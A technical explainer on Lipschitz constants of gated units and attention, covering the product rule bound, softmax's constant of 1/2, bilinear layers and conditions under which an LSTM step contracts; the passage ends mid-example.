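# Lipschitz continuity of gates and attention, and why the multiplied factors must be bounded

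## What a Lipschitz constant is, and how gates and attention multiply their inputs

Lipschitz continuity is a limit on how fast a function can change. A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number K such that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than K times that distance:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

The smallest K that works is the Lipschitz constant of f, written Lip(f). The function tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, has a maximum slope of 1, so Lip(tanh) = 1. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit. It rises by 201 between x = 100 and x = 101, and by 2001 between x = 1000 and x = 1001. On the interval from −B to B, however, its slope is at most 2B, so K = 2B works there. A bound that holds only on a stated set is called a local Lipschitz bound, while a global one holds for all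 inputs. The function x² is x times x, a product of two quantities that both grow with the input, and several common parts of neural networks have the same form.

A neural network's Lipschitz constant is useful mainly because it limits how much a small perturbation of the input can change the output. If a classifier has Lipschitz constant K, then changing its input by a distance ε moves its output scores by at most Kε. If the winning class leads by enough, the prediction provably stays the same, and the size of change below which this holds is called the certified radius. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) lists other uses, including guarantees about generalisation and the design of invertible networks.

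Another reason comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a state h from each step to the next. Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, define such a network as stable if, for every input, the map from old state to new state has a Lipschitz constant λ below 1, which makes the map a contraction. If two copies of a stable network start in different states and read the same inputs, their states move closer together. With λ = 0.9, the gap after 50 steps is at most about half a percent of its original size. The state also stays bounded. If a single step from the zero state never produces a state larger than b, the state in the long run stays within b/(1 − λ), whatever the inputs. The drawback, which Miller and Hardt point out, is that a stable network has no long-term memory, because the effect of old inputs fades too.

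### Norms, Jacobians and the composition rule

"Distance" in the definition means a norm, and one has to say which. The function that adds up 100 numbers has a constant of 100 if distance is the largest change in any entry (the ∞-norm), 10 if it is Euclidean length (the 2-norm), and 1 if it is the sum of the absolute changes (the 1-norm). In a fixed finite dimension, the choice of norm does not affect whether a finite constant exists, but it can change the value a great deal, so a certificate that leaves out the norm is not much use.

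The Lipschitz constant of the map x → Wx + b is the operator norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch a vector. The bias b does not affect the constant because it shifts every output equally. In the 2-norm, the operator norm is the largest singular value of W (also called the spectral norm), and in the ∞-norm it is the largest sum of absolute values along a row.

The Jacobian J(x) of a nonlinear function, the matrix of its partial derivatives at x, is the linear map that approximates how the function changes near x. The function's Lipschitz constant is the supremum of ‖J(x)‖ over all x. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in their survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that this equality needs a convex domain. The proof involves integrating the derivative along the straight line from x to y, so that line must stay inside the domain, as it does in a ball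 or a box. The equality also holds for functions with kinks, such as the activation function ReLU, max(0, x), because a locally Lipschitz function has a derivative almost everywhere and the supremum can skip the remaining points.

By this criterion, a function has no Lipschitz constant if the norm of its Jacobian grows without limit along some sequence of inputs.

The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants, Lip(g∘f) ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f), and the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. This makes it easy to bound an ordinary network, in which each layer applies a linear map and then ReLU or tanh. ReLU and tanh both have constant 1, so the bound is the product of the operator norms of the weight matrices. For example, three layers with norms 2, 3 and 1.5 give a bound of 9.

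The product bound never underestimates the true constant, but it may be far too large. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing the true constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, which makes it impractical for large ones. They also explained that the product bound is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, which usually does not happen. In an idealised case where one direction dominates each layer and these directions are random, every activation layer multiplies the overestimate by about π, so the bound is roughly 100 times too large for five linear layers.

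### The constants of sigmoid, tanh and softmax

Gates use the sigmoid, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope, σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), peaks at 1/4 when u = 0. The slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(u), peaks at 1, also when u = 0. Both functions act on each entry separately, so their Jacobians are diagonal and the Lipschitz constants 1/4 and 1 hold in every p-norm. Older papers often list the sigmoid's constant as 1, as Scaman and Virmaux do. That is a valid upper bound but four times larger than necessary, and Luo and colleagues correct it.

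The softmax turns n numbers s₁, …, sₙ into n positive weights that sum to 1, by aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ). Many works took its Lipschitz constant to be 1, and at least one reported 1/4. Others had shown that 1/2 is an upper bound in the 2-norm. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the constant is exactly 1/2 in every p-norm.

The upper bound follows from the column sums of the softmax Jacobian. Column i has aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) on the diagonal and −aᵢaⱼ everywhere else. Since the weights sum to 1, the absolute values in the column add up to 2aᵢ(1 − aᵢ), which is at most 1/2. The largest such column sum is the operator norm in the 1-norm, and the largest row sum is the operator norm in the ∞-norm. The matrix is symmetric, so both norms are at most 1/2, and a standard interpolation inequality, ‖A‖ₚ ≤ ‖A‖₁^(1/p) · ‖A‖_∞^(1−1/p), extends the bound to every p between 1 and ∞.

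For p = 1 and p = ∞, any input that produces a weight of 1/2 reaches the bound of 1/2 exactly. For the norms in between, with more than two entries, inputs only approach the bound as two of the weights go to 1/2 each and the others go to zero. Nair perturbed the attention scores of two language models on prompts from the PIQA benchmark and measured ratios of up to 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. A certificate that uses 1 as the constant is therefore looser than necessary by a factor of two, while one that uses 1/4 is invalid.

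### Where the products are

All of the easy bounds above depend on W staying fixed when x changes, which is always true of an ordinary layer. Scaman and Virmaux point out that multiplication is not Lipschitz as a function of both W and x, and becomes Lipschitz only when W is constant. In gates and attention, a function of x takes the place of W, so the bound has to account for how large each factor can get as well as how fast it changes.

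The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with two states, a hidden state h and a cell state c, which is its internal memory. In the notation of Miller and Hardt, one step on the input x_t is:

```
f_t = σ(W_f h_{t−1} + U_f x_t)          forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i h_{t−1} + U_i x_t)          input gate
o_t = σ(W_o h_{t−1} + U_o x_t)          output gate
z_t = tanh(W_z h_{t−1} + U_z x_t)       candidate
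c_t = i_t ∘ z_t + f_t ∘ c_{t−1}         PRODUCTS: i ∘ z and f ∘ c
h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t)                   PRODUCT:  o ∘ tanh(c)
```

The sign ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. Here, a gate is a factor that scales another signal in this way, usually a sigmoid of a linear map. The forget gate sets how much old memory is kept, the input gate sets how much new content is added, and the output gate sets how much of the memory reaches the rest of the network.

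*Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification* (De Carli, Previtali and colleagues, 2026) gives ranges of 0 to 1 for the gates and −1 to 1 for the candidate and the hidden state, while the cell state can be any real number. So i∘z and o∘tanh(c) each multiply two bounded quantities, but f∘c does not, because tanh is applied to c only when computing the output, and the equations don't bound the c carried to the next step. For a single unit with W_f = 1, a half-open forget gate (f = 0.5) and c = 50, a small change in h changes f∘c by 12.5 times as much. With c = 500, it changes f∘c by 125 times as much.

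Not every LSTM has these equations. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) tests a version whose gates also take the cell state as input, so the uncapped cell state appears inside the sigmoids as well. A bound for one version does not automatically hold for the other.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has only one state. Leaving out biases, and with z now standing for a gate:

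```
r_t = σ(W_r h_{t−1} + U_r x_t)                reset gate
z_t = σ(W_z h_{t−1} + U_z x_t)                update gate
n_t = tanh(W_n (r_t ∘ h_{t−1}) + U_n x_t)     PRODUCT:  r ∘ h
h_t = z_t ∘ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ∘ n_t         PRODUCTS: z ∘ h and (1 − z) ∘ n
```

There are again three products, but every factor is bounded. The new state is an entry-by-entry weighted average of the old state and a tanh, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 stays there. The LSTM lacks this bound because its forget and input gates are independent and can both be close to 1 at once, whereas z and 1 − z always sum to 1. The starting state still needs to be checked, because the usual software starts from zero but accepts any initial state.

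The Lipschitz bound for a GRU also depends on where the code applies the reset gate. PyTorch's *GRU* applies it after the matrix multiplication, as r∘(W_n h + b), for efficiency. Chung and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that applying it before the multiplication worked equally well. In PyTorch's form, the gate multiplies W_n h + b, so the bound depends on the size of that whole expression, including the bias, which doesn't affect the bound for an ordinary layer.

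Attention, the central operation of the transformer architecture of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, has no recurrent state. A single attention head takes a whole sequence of vectors x₁, …, xₙ and computes, for each position i:

```
q_i = W_Q x_i,   k_i = W_K x_i,   v_i = W_V x_i     query, key, value
s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d                             PRODUCT: query times key
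a_ij = softmax of s_i1, …, s_in, at entry j
y_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j                                  PRODUCT: weight times value
```

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and s_ij is the score. The product of queries and keys is inside the softmax, and the product of weights and values is outside it. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so each output is a weighted average of the values. The softmax doesn't bound the values, queries or keys, which all grow with the inputs. Doubling every input vector doubles both the queries and the keys, which quadruples every score.

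Dividing by √d controls the typical size of a score but does not bound it, because a bound has to cover the worst case. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division because large scores push the softmax into regions where its gradient almost vanishes, and the dot product of two random vectors has variance d when their d entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

A bound on attention also depends on which inputs can vary. Some attention layers in the original transformer take their queries from one part of the network and their keys and values from another. If only the queries vary, the keys and values are constants, as W was, and the composition rule gives the global 2-norm bound ‖K‖ · ‖V‖ / (2√d), where K and V are the matrices whose rows are the keys and the values. This bound does not apply to self-attention, because the queries, keys and values all come from the same vectors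 and change together.

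## Deciding whether a product unit is Lipschitz

The smallest multiplicative unit takes two numbers, x and y, and returns xy. Its gradient is (y, x), whose length √(x² + y²) grows without limit away from the origin, so multiplication has no Lipschitz constant on the plane. The same result follows without calculus, because the step from (0, t) to (1, t) has length 1 in every p-norm and changes the product from 0 to t. For any proposed constant K, choosing t = K + 1 makes this change larger than K allows.

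On a box with |x| ≤ A and |y| ≤ B, the gradient of xy is longest at a corner, so the Lipschitz constant is √(A² + B²) in the Euclidean norm. If the ∞-norm measures the input, the constant is A + B, because x and y can then both move by the full distance. For A = 1 and B = 100, the two constants are 100.005 and 101. Even if x is the output of a gate, which never exceeds 1, the constant is about 100 because y can be as large as 100.

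### The product rule bound

In a network, the two factors are functions f and g of the same input. To bound their product, take two inputs x and x′, then subtract and add the mixed term f(x)g(x′):

```
f(x)g(x) − f(x′)g(x′)
  = f(x)g(x) − f(x)g(x′) + f(x)g(x′) − f(x′)g(x′)
  = f(x) [g(x) − g(x′)]  +  g(x′) [f(x) − f(x′)]
```

Each bracket now contains the change of a single function, which its Lipschitz constant limits. Replacing the multipliers f(x) and g(x′) by their largest possible sizes gives the product rule bound:

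Lip(fg) ≤ sup|f| · Lip(g) + sup|g| · Lip(f).

*Neural Flows* (Biloš, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) derives it this way. For vectors multiplied entry by entry, sup|f| is the largest absolute value any single entry can take, not the length of the whole vector. A layer of 1,000 sigmoid gates therefore has sup|f| = 1, not √1000, even when distances are Euclidean.

The product rule is easy to overlook. Luo's thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), has a section of such inequalities that covers compositions, sums and concatenations but not products. Those rules still give a bound for fg if it is treated as the map x → (f(x), g(x)) followed by multiplication on a box, but the bound is looser. For a sigmoid gate with size up to 1 and Lipschitz constant 1/4, and a signal with size up to 100 and constant 1, they give about 103 in the Euclidean norm, while the product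 rule gives 1 · 1 + 100 · 1/4 = 26.

The right-hand side is finite if f and g are bounded and Lipschitz. Piatti, Iannucci and Cass make similar assumptions in *Structured Neural SDEs for Functional Calibration* (2026) for a model of random processes in which each layer gates the next. Their gates are Lipschitz, the gate that rescales the next layer stays within a fixed distance of 1, and the gate that adds an offset is bounded because a normalisation step precedes it.

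### What fails when a condition is missing

The product σ(u)·v is not Lipschitz when v can be any number, even though both factors are Lipschitz and the sigmoid is bounded. Its slope with respect to u is σ′(u)·v, which has size |v|/4 at u = 0 and so grows without bound as |v| grows. The same is true of the product of the LSTM's forget gate and cell state. The gated linear unit (GLU) also has this form. In their survey, *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), Chrysos, Wu and colleagues write it as one linear map of the input times the sigmoid of another.

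The slope with respect to u is largest when the gate is half open. For v = 400, it is 100 at u = 0 but only about 2.7 at u = 5, where the sigmoid has almost levelled off. A certificate can use the smaller slope only if it also proves that u stays near 5 for every input in the stated set.

If instead |v| ≤ B, the unit is Lipschitz. In the ∞-norm, the product rule gives an upper bound of B/4 + 1 on its Lipschitz constant, and the exact constant is (B + 1)²/(4B) for B ≥ 1. For B = 10, the bound is 3.5 and the exact constant is about 3.03.

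Boundedness alone does not make a product Lipschitz. The function sin(x²) stays between −1 and 1, but its slope, 2x·cos(x²), is unbounded because the waves get narrower as x grows. Multiplying it by the constant function 1, which is both bounded and Lipschitz, therefore gives a product with no Lipschitz constant. A less artificial example is σ(xy), a sigmoid applied to a product. Its slope with respect to x is y/4 at x = 0, which grows without limit as y does. So even when the outer function is a sigmoid or softmax, the expression inside it still has to be checked, and in self-attention that expression is a product of queries and keys.

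A restricted input set can supply the missing bound. *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio* (2018) includes a lemma that the product of any two Lipschitz functions is Lipschitz on a set of finite diameter. The reason is that a Lipschitz function cannot get far from its starting value in a limited distance. On a ball of radius R around x₀,

|f(x)| ≤ |f(x₀)| + R · Lip(f),

and the same holds for g. Putting both into the product rule gives a local bound that needs only the two Lipschitz constants and one evaluation of the network:

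|f(x₀)| · Lip(g) + |g(x₀)| · Lip(f) + 2R · Lip(f) · Lip(g).

The last term shows how a larger set increases the Lipschitz bound. Restricting the set does not help when the gate jumps, for example from 0 to 1 at u = 0, because the gate has no finite Lipschitz constant on any ball around the jump, however small.

### How loose the bound is

The unit σ(u)·tanh(w) meets all four conditions. Both factors have size at most 1, and their Lipschitz constants are 1/4 and 1, so the product rule gives 1 · 1 + 1 · 1/4 = 5/4. The true constant in the ∞-norm is 1. To see this, write s for σ(u) and t for |tanh(w)|, both between 0 and 1. The absolute slopes with respect to u and w add up to

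s(1 − s)t + s(1 − t²).

The first term is at most 1 − s, because st ≤ 1, and the second is at most s, so the sum never exceeds 1. It approaches 1 when w = 0 and the gate is almost fully open.

The bound of 5/4 is valid but 25% too large, because it combines four worst cases that cannot occur together. The slope of tanh is 1 only at w = 0, where tanh itself is 0, and the slope of the sigmoid is 1/4 only where the sigmoid itself is 1/2. The gap is wider for a product of two sigmoids. The rule gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 in the ∞-norm, while the exact constant is 8/27 (about 0.30), reached when both sigmoids equal 2/3.

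This looseness affected a design by Biloš and colleagues. They wanted an invertible layer that updates a state h as a GRU does, by adding z∘(c − h), where z is the update gate and c the candidate. Such a layer is invertible if the added term has a Lipschitz constant below 1. They multiplied the sigmoid of the reset gate by a number β and that of the update gate by a number α, kept every entry of h between −1 and 1, and made the networks inside the gates and the candidate contractions. The product rule then gives 5β/4 for the reset gate times the state, and

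α(5β/4 + 1) + 2 · α/4

for the added term. With β = 4/5 and α = 2/5 this equals 1, and the contractions inside push the true constant below it.

A sharper calculation would have let both gates open 25% wider. A gate at value s has slope s(1 − s), and s + s(1 − s) = 1 − (1 − s)², which is less than 1. In the ∞-norm, this expression can replace the 5/4 for the reset gate, and the same argument applies to the update gate, so β = 1 and α = 1/2 are small enough.

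The product bound for an ordinary network can be even looser. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)). The product of the layer constants is a million, but the output is always 0, so the true constant is 0. The paper also cites cases in which the product bound was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

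Part of the excess can come from how a network's weights are scaled, and removing that part takes little computation. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's output. For a small image classifier, Kuang and colleagues searched for the best such scaling and lowered the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A more elaborate method based on semidefinite programming (a type of convex optimisation) reached 17.88 in almost five minutes. The product rule bound has no excess of this kind, because multiplying f by a constant and dividing g by it leaves both terms unchanged.

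### Products that are Lipschitz although a factor is unbounded

The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The activation function SiLU, also called Swish, is x·σ(x). The factor x is unbounded, so the product rule gives no finite bound on the whole line, and on the interval from −B to B it gives 1 + B/4. The actual slope is

σ(x) + x·σ(x)(1 − σ(x)).

For large positive x, the gate's slope σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) shrinks like e^(−x), much faster than x grows, so the second term vanishes and the total slope tends to 1. For large negative x, both terms vanish. The total slope peaks at about 1.1, near x = 2.4. GELU, which replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative normal distribution, has the same structure, and its Lipschitz constant is about 1.13 according to Luo's thesis.

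*Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling* (2019) uses this fact to build an activation function called LipSwish, x·σ(βx)/1.1, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for every positive β. The slope of x·σ(βx) depends only on the product βx, so changing β does not change the maximum slope.

The exception depends on both factors using the same variable. In SiLU, the gate has always levelled off when x is large, whereas in σ(u)·v, v can be large while u is 0. Consider a single GLU output (w·x)σ(v·x), with weight vectors w and v. If w is a multiple of v, the output is a rescaled SiLU and has a finite Lipschitz constant. Otherwise, some inputs keep v·x at 0 while w·x grows, so the output has no finite constant unless v is zero. Trained weight vectors are practically never exact multiples of each other.

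A bias in the gate is less harmful but still changes the Lipschitz constant. The function x·σ(x − 40) is Lipschitz, but its slope at x = 40, where the gate is half open, is 1/2 + 40/4 = 10.5, so a certificate that uses 1.1, the bound for x·σ(x), is invalid for this unit.

A product can be Lipschitz even when both of its factors are unbounded. For example, √(1 + |x|) is unbounded and has a slope of at most 1/2, and its square, 1 + |x|, has Lipschitz constant 1. So if the product rule gives an infinite bound for factors that share their inputs, the next step is to compute the gradient of the whole product and check whether it is bounded.

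### Multiplication inside a convolutional network

In *Lipschitz Properties for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Balan, Singh and Zou (2017) treated pointwise multiplication as a building block of networks and gave LSTM gating as an example. They studied networks of convolution filters and nonlinearities, some of which multiply the outputs of two branches. Their theorem gives a finite Lipschitz bound only for inputs whose ∞-norm is at most 1, meaning the signal never exceeds 1 in size at any point.

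Balan and colleagues first show that the limit on the input carries over to every later layer. The absolute weights of each filter sum (or, for continuous signals, integrate) to at most 1, so a filter cannot push a signal past the limit, and the product of two numbers of size at most 1 also has size at most 1. They then add and subtract a mixed term as above, measuring distances in the 2-norm but the size of the factors in the ∞-norm. The squared change of the product is at most twice the sum of the squared changes of the two branches, where the factor of 2 comes from working with squared distances.

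They also considered networks that square every filter output. For inputs with values up to R, where R is at least 1/4, their theorem requires the absolute weights of each filter to sum to at most 1/(2R). This limit shrinks as the input range grows, and is 0.05 for R = 10. If the input is unbounded, they suggest passing it through R·tanh first. The result then holds for all inputs, but R·tanh(x) has slope R at zero, which multiplies the final constant by R. R·tanh(x/R) has the same range and a slope of 1 at zero.

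A follow-up paper by the same three researchers, *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), bounds the nonlinearities instead of the input. Each signal must pass through a function whose values have magnitude at most 1 before being multiplied. The product of K such signals then gets the same factor K in the squared bound as a sum of K signals.

These results do not by themselves cover the memory of an LSTM. The 2017 theorem is for networks whose only merging operation is multiplication, but the LSTM's cell state is a sum of two products. Two products of size at most 1 can add up to 2, so the next step may start with a cell state as large as 2.

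### Stacked products and bilinear layers

A bilinear layer multiplies two linear maps of the same input elementwise, (Wx + b)∘(Vx + c), with no sigmoid or other activation function. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) argues that these layers are easier to analyse than ordinary ones, because linear operations and a three-dimensional array of weights describe them completely. However, it is harder to derive Lipschitz bounds for them, because neither factor is bounded.

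*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) expands the layer into a quadratic part Wx∘Vx, a linear part in which each bias multiplies the other linear map, and a constant. So the biases b and c affect the Lipschitz constant here, unlike in an ordinary layer. On a ball of radius R around zero, without biases, the product rule gives the 2-norm bound

R · (row norm of W · ‖V‖ + row norm of V · ‖W‖),

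where the row norm is the largest Euclidean length among the rows of a matrix. It appears because no entry of Wx can exceed R times the length of the corresponding row. With biases, the largest entry of b in absolute value adds to the first factor's size, and that of c to the second's.

Stacking such layers makes the growth polynomial, with a degree that doubles at each layer. The first layer produces terms like x², the second multiplies two of these to get x⁴, and the third produces x⁸. As Chrysos and colleagues note, N layers of degree 2 have a total degree of 2^N. The slope of x^(2^N) at x = R is 2^N · R^(2^N − 1). For five layers, this is about 1.2 at R = 0.9, 32 at R = 1, about 614 at R = 1.1 and about 69 billion at R = 2. This is why Balan and colleagues need to limit the size of the signals to 1 if the filters can have a total weight of 1.

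The degree grows more slowly if each layer multiplies the previous result by a new linear map of the original input. Zhu, Latorre and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling the Complexity and Lipschitz Constant improves polynomial nets*, bound networks of this kind and also products of k linear maps, f(x) = C(U₁x ∘ … ∘ U_k x). For inputs with entries between −1 and 1, such as scaled pixels, the ∞-norm constant of f is at most

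k · ‖C‖ · ‖U₁‖ ⋯ ‖U_k‖.

The factor k comes from applying the product rule repeatedly, which gives k terms. In each term, a different factor changes while the others are at their largest. On a box of size R, an extra factor of R^(k−1) appears. Zhu and colleagues limited these matrix norms during training and found a range of limits that improved both accuracy and resistance to adversarial attacks.

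Bounding the factors before multiplying them also controls the growth. Godfrey and Gashler (2018), in *Leveraging Product as an Activation Function in Deep Networks*, built a recurrent gated unit that applies a sigmoid to all values and then multiplies them in pairs, so both factors lie between 0 and 1. On a series of carbon dioxide measurements, its mean squared error was 0.12, compared with 0.085 for an LSTM network with three times as many parameters.

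Normalisation is the more common remedy, but bounding a unit's output does not by itself make the unit Lipschitz. Dividing the input of a bilinear layer by its own length, as the web article *Normalisation* recommends, bounds the output, but the result can jump at the origin, so the article is wrong to conclude that it is guaranteed to be Lipschitz. For example, the unit x₁x₂/(x₁² + x₂²) outputs 1/2 at (t, t) and −1/2 at (t, −t) for every nonzero t, however small. Dividing by √(‖x‖² + ε) instead, with a small positive ε, removes the jump. The normalisation step then has Lipschitz constant 1/√ε, which is 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶. The article is right that batch normalisation is no substitute, because dividing by an average over many inputs rescales the factors without bounding them for each input.

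### Softmax-weighted averages and a classification

The weighted average Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ in attention is also a product unit, with the softmax weights and the values as its factors. For simplicity, let the values be single numbers. With fixed weights, the average is linear in the values, and its Lipschitz constant in the ∞-norm is 1 because the weights sum to 1.

If the values are fixed and the scores vary, the slope with respect to score i is aᵢ(vᵢ − y), where aᵢ is the weight on vᵢ and y is the current weighted average. The absolute slopes add up to the weighted average distance of the values from y. This sum is at most half the gap between the largest and smallest values, and it reaches that limit when those two values have weight 1/2 each. Adding 1,000 to every value doesn't change the slopes, because they depend on the values only through their differences. With two entries, the unit is v₂ +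 σ(s₁ − s₂)(v₁ − v₂), a sigmoid gate that multiplies the difference between the values.

If scores and values both vary, the spread of the values can grow without limit, and so can the slope with respect to the scores. If all values lie between −B and B, the Lipschitz constant is B + 1. This calculation takes the scores as inputs, but in self-attention the scores are also products, so that case needs a separate argument.

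The table gives ∞-norm constants, with B at least 1 in the row for σ(u)·v.

| Unit | Lipschitz on all inputs? | Constant | Bound needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | No | A + B for x in [−A, A] and y in [−B, B] | Both factors |
| x² | No | 2B for x in [−B, B] | The input |
| σ(u)·v | No | (B + 1)²/(4B) for v in [−B, B] | v |
| σ(u)·tanh(w) | Yes | 1 (product rule: 5/4) | None |
| SiLU, x·σ(x) | Yes | About 1.1 (product rule: infinite) | None |
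| Softmax average, weights fixed | Yes | 1 | None |
| Softmax average, values fixed | Yes, in the scores | Half the gap between largest and smallest value | None, but the constant depends on the values |
| Softmax average, neither fixed | No | B + 1 for values in [−B, B] | The values |

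## Bounding the LSTM state and making each step contract

The LSTM's forget gate multiplies an unbounded cell state c, so the map from one state to the next is not Lipschitz on the whole state space. Miller and Hardt therefore bound c before they compare two steps. Their bound follows from the recurrence, because a forget gate below 1 discards part of the old memory at every step.

The original LSTM had no forget gate. *Learning to Forget* (Gers et al., 2000) added one because the state could otherwise grow indefinitely and make the network break down. Without the gate, each step can add up to 1 to the size of the cell state, so the only bound after t steps is t. *LSTM-UT* (Kavuncu and Hafez, 2026) found the same problem in a transformer that applies one block repeatedly and carries an LSTM-style cell between repeats. It trained the model to compute up to 12 steps of a cellular automaton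 and then ran it for 60. With a forget gate, the model got 99.7% of the final rows exactly right, averaged over five training runs. Without one, the average was 43%, and the worst run stayed accurate only to step 19.

### The bound on the cell state

Write f_t for the forget gate at step t, and f for the largest value that any of its entries can take on the allowed inputs. The input gate and the candidate both have size at most 1, so

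|c_t| ≤ 1 + f · |c_{t−1}|.

Starting from c = 0, the successive bounds are 1, 1 + f, 1 + f + f² and so on. They never exceed the sum of the whole geometric series:

|c_t| ≤ 1/(1 − f).

This needs f to be strictly below 1. A sigmoid is below 1 at any finite argument, but it gets arbitrarily close to 1 if the argument can grow without limit, so the weights and the inputs have to be bounded. The hidden state causes no trouble, because it is a gate times a tanh and never exceeds 1. If B is the largest size of any input entry and b the largest forget-gate bias, then f is at most σ(u), with

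u = ‖W_f‖ + B‖U_f‖ + b.

All matrix norms here are ∞-norms (largest absolute row sums).

Since 1/(1 − σ(u)) = 1 + e^u, the cell bound grows exponentially with the forget gate's weights. It is 2 for u = 0, 10 for u ≈ 2.2 and about 22,000 for u = 10. The step is still Lipschitz with a bound of 22,000, but that bound is too large for a useful certificate. If no bias is negative, f = σ(u) is at least 0.5, so the cell bound is at least 2. Negative biases can lower it if the calculation keeps their sign.

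Miller and Hardt assume that the network starts from zero, but the same bound holds for any c₀ whose entries have absolute value at most 1/(1 − f), because 1 + f/(1 − f) = 1/(1 − f). The states with |c| ≤ 1/(1 − f) and |h| ≤ 1 therefore form an invariant set, which the network cannot leave once inside. If c₀ is larger, its excess over the bound is multiplied by at most f at each step. With f = 0.9 and c₀ = 100, the cell state is below 10.5 after 50 steps.

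The number 1/(1 − f) also measures how long the cell retains information. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) explains that a state that keeps a fraction 1 − α of its value at each step falls to 1/e of its original value in about 1/α steps. A longer memory of this kind therefore requires a larger cell bound. A forget gate that stays at 0.9 gives a memory of about 10 steps and a bound of 10, while one that stays at 0.99 gives about 100 steps and a bound of 100.

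### From a bounded state to a contraction

Now let two copies of the network read the same input from different states in the invariant set. Write Δc and Δh for the largest differences between their cell states and between their hidden states, C for the cell bound 1/(1 − f), and c₊ for the cell state after the step. Adding and subtracting a mixed term in each product, as in the product rule, gives

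```
change in i∘z          ≤  (‖W_i‖/4 + ‖W_z‖) · Δh
change in f_t∘c        ≤  f · Δc  +  C · ‖W_f‖/4 · Δh
change in o∘tanh(c₊)   ≤  ‖W_o‖/4 · Δh  +  change in c₊
```

The quarters are the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid, and C appears where a change in the forget gate multiplies the cell state. Adding the three lines shows that the new gap, measured as the larger of the two differences, is at most λ times the old one, where

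λ = f + (‖W_i‖ + ‖W_o‖ + C‖W_f‖)/4 + ‖W_z‖.

The step is a contraction if λ < 1. The forget gate has already used up f of this, which leaves 1 − f for the other four terms. Miller and Hardt give each of them a quarter of the remainder and arrive at these sufficient conditions:

- ‖W_i‖ and ‖W_o‖ below 1 − f
- ‖W_z‖ at most (1 − f)/4
- ‖W_f‖ below (1 − f)²

The condition on the forget-gate weights is squared because it contains two factors of 1 − f. The first is the room left for contraction, which limits all the weights. The second comes from the bound on the cell state, which means that ‖W_f‖/(1 − f) must be kept small, rather than just ‖W_f‖.

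| Largest forget gate f | Cell bound | ‖W_i‖, ‖W_o‖ below | ‖W_z‖ at most | ‖W_f‖ below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |

These limits apply to the sum of the absolute values in a whole row. With 1,000 hidden units and f = 0.9, the average absolute value of a forget-gate weight must be below 0.00001, so the gate can hardly respond to the hidden state.

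Computing λ directly is a better way to check a trained network than testing the conditions one by one, because the equal split is arbitrary. With f = 0.5 and gates that barely depend on the hidden state, ‖W_z‖ could be almost 0.5, four times the separate limit. λ also gives the rate of contraction, which the separate conditions do not.

Bounding the cell state does not by itself make each step contract. *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity* (2026) uses the cell bound C to compare two trained LSTMs whose gates differ slightly. At a common state, an error in the forget gate counts C times as much as an equal error in the input gate or the candidate. Limiting how this difference builds up over many steps requires a Lipschitz constant for the full state update, which, according to the paper, must be verified from all the recurrent and gate weights.

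*Rényi Divergence in General Hidden Markov Models* (2021) gives a later variant of these conditions that uses the expected size of the forget gate instead of its largest value, f. The variant is easier to satisfy when the gate is nearly open only on rare inputs. But it establishes contraction only on average over random inputs, so it doesn't guarantee contraction for every input.

### Why the Euclidean result needs several steps

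The argument above measures the gap by its largest entry (the ∞-norm). A step can shrink the ∞-norm and still increase the Euclidean norm by spreading a change in one entry over many. If a change of 1 in a single entry becomes a change of 0.9 in each of 100 entries, the ∞-norm falls from 1 to 0.9 while the Euclidean norm rises from 1 to 9.

Miller and Hardt leave open whether a single LSTM step is also a Euclidean contraction, but their conditions alone do not make it one. For example, an LSTM could have 1,024 hidden units, f = 0.5, and a matrix W_z with 0.125 everywhere in its first column and zeros elsewhere. Every row sum is 0.125, which the conditions allow. If the input gate is almost fully open and the candidate is near zero, a small change δ in the first hidden unit changes every entry of the cell state by about 0.125δ, so the cell state changes by a Euclidean length of about 0.125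 · √1024 · δ = 4δ.

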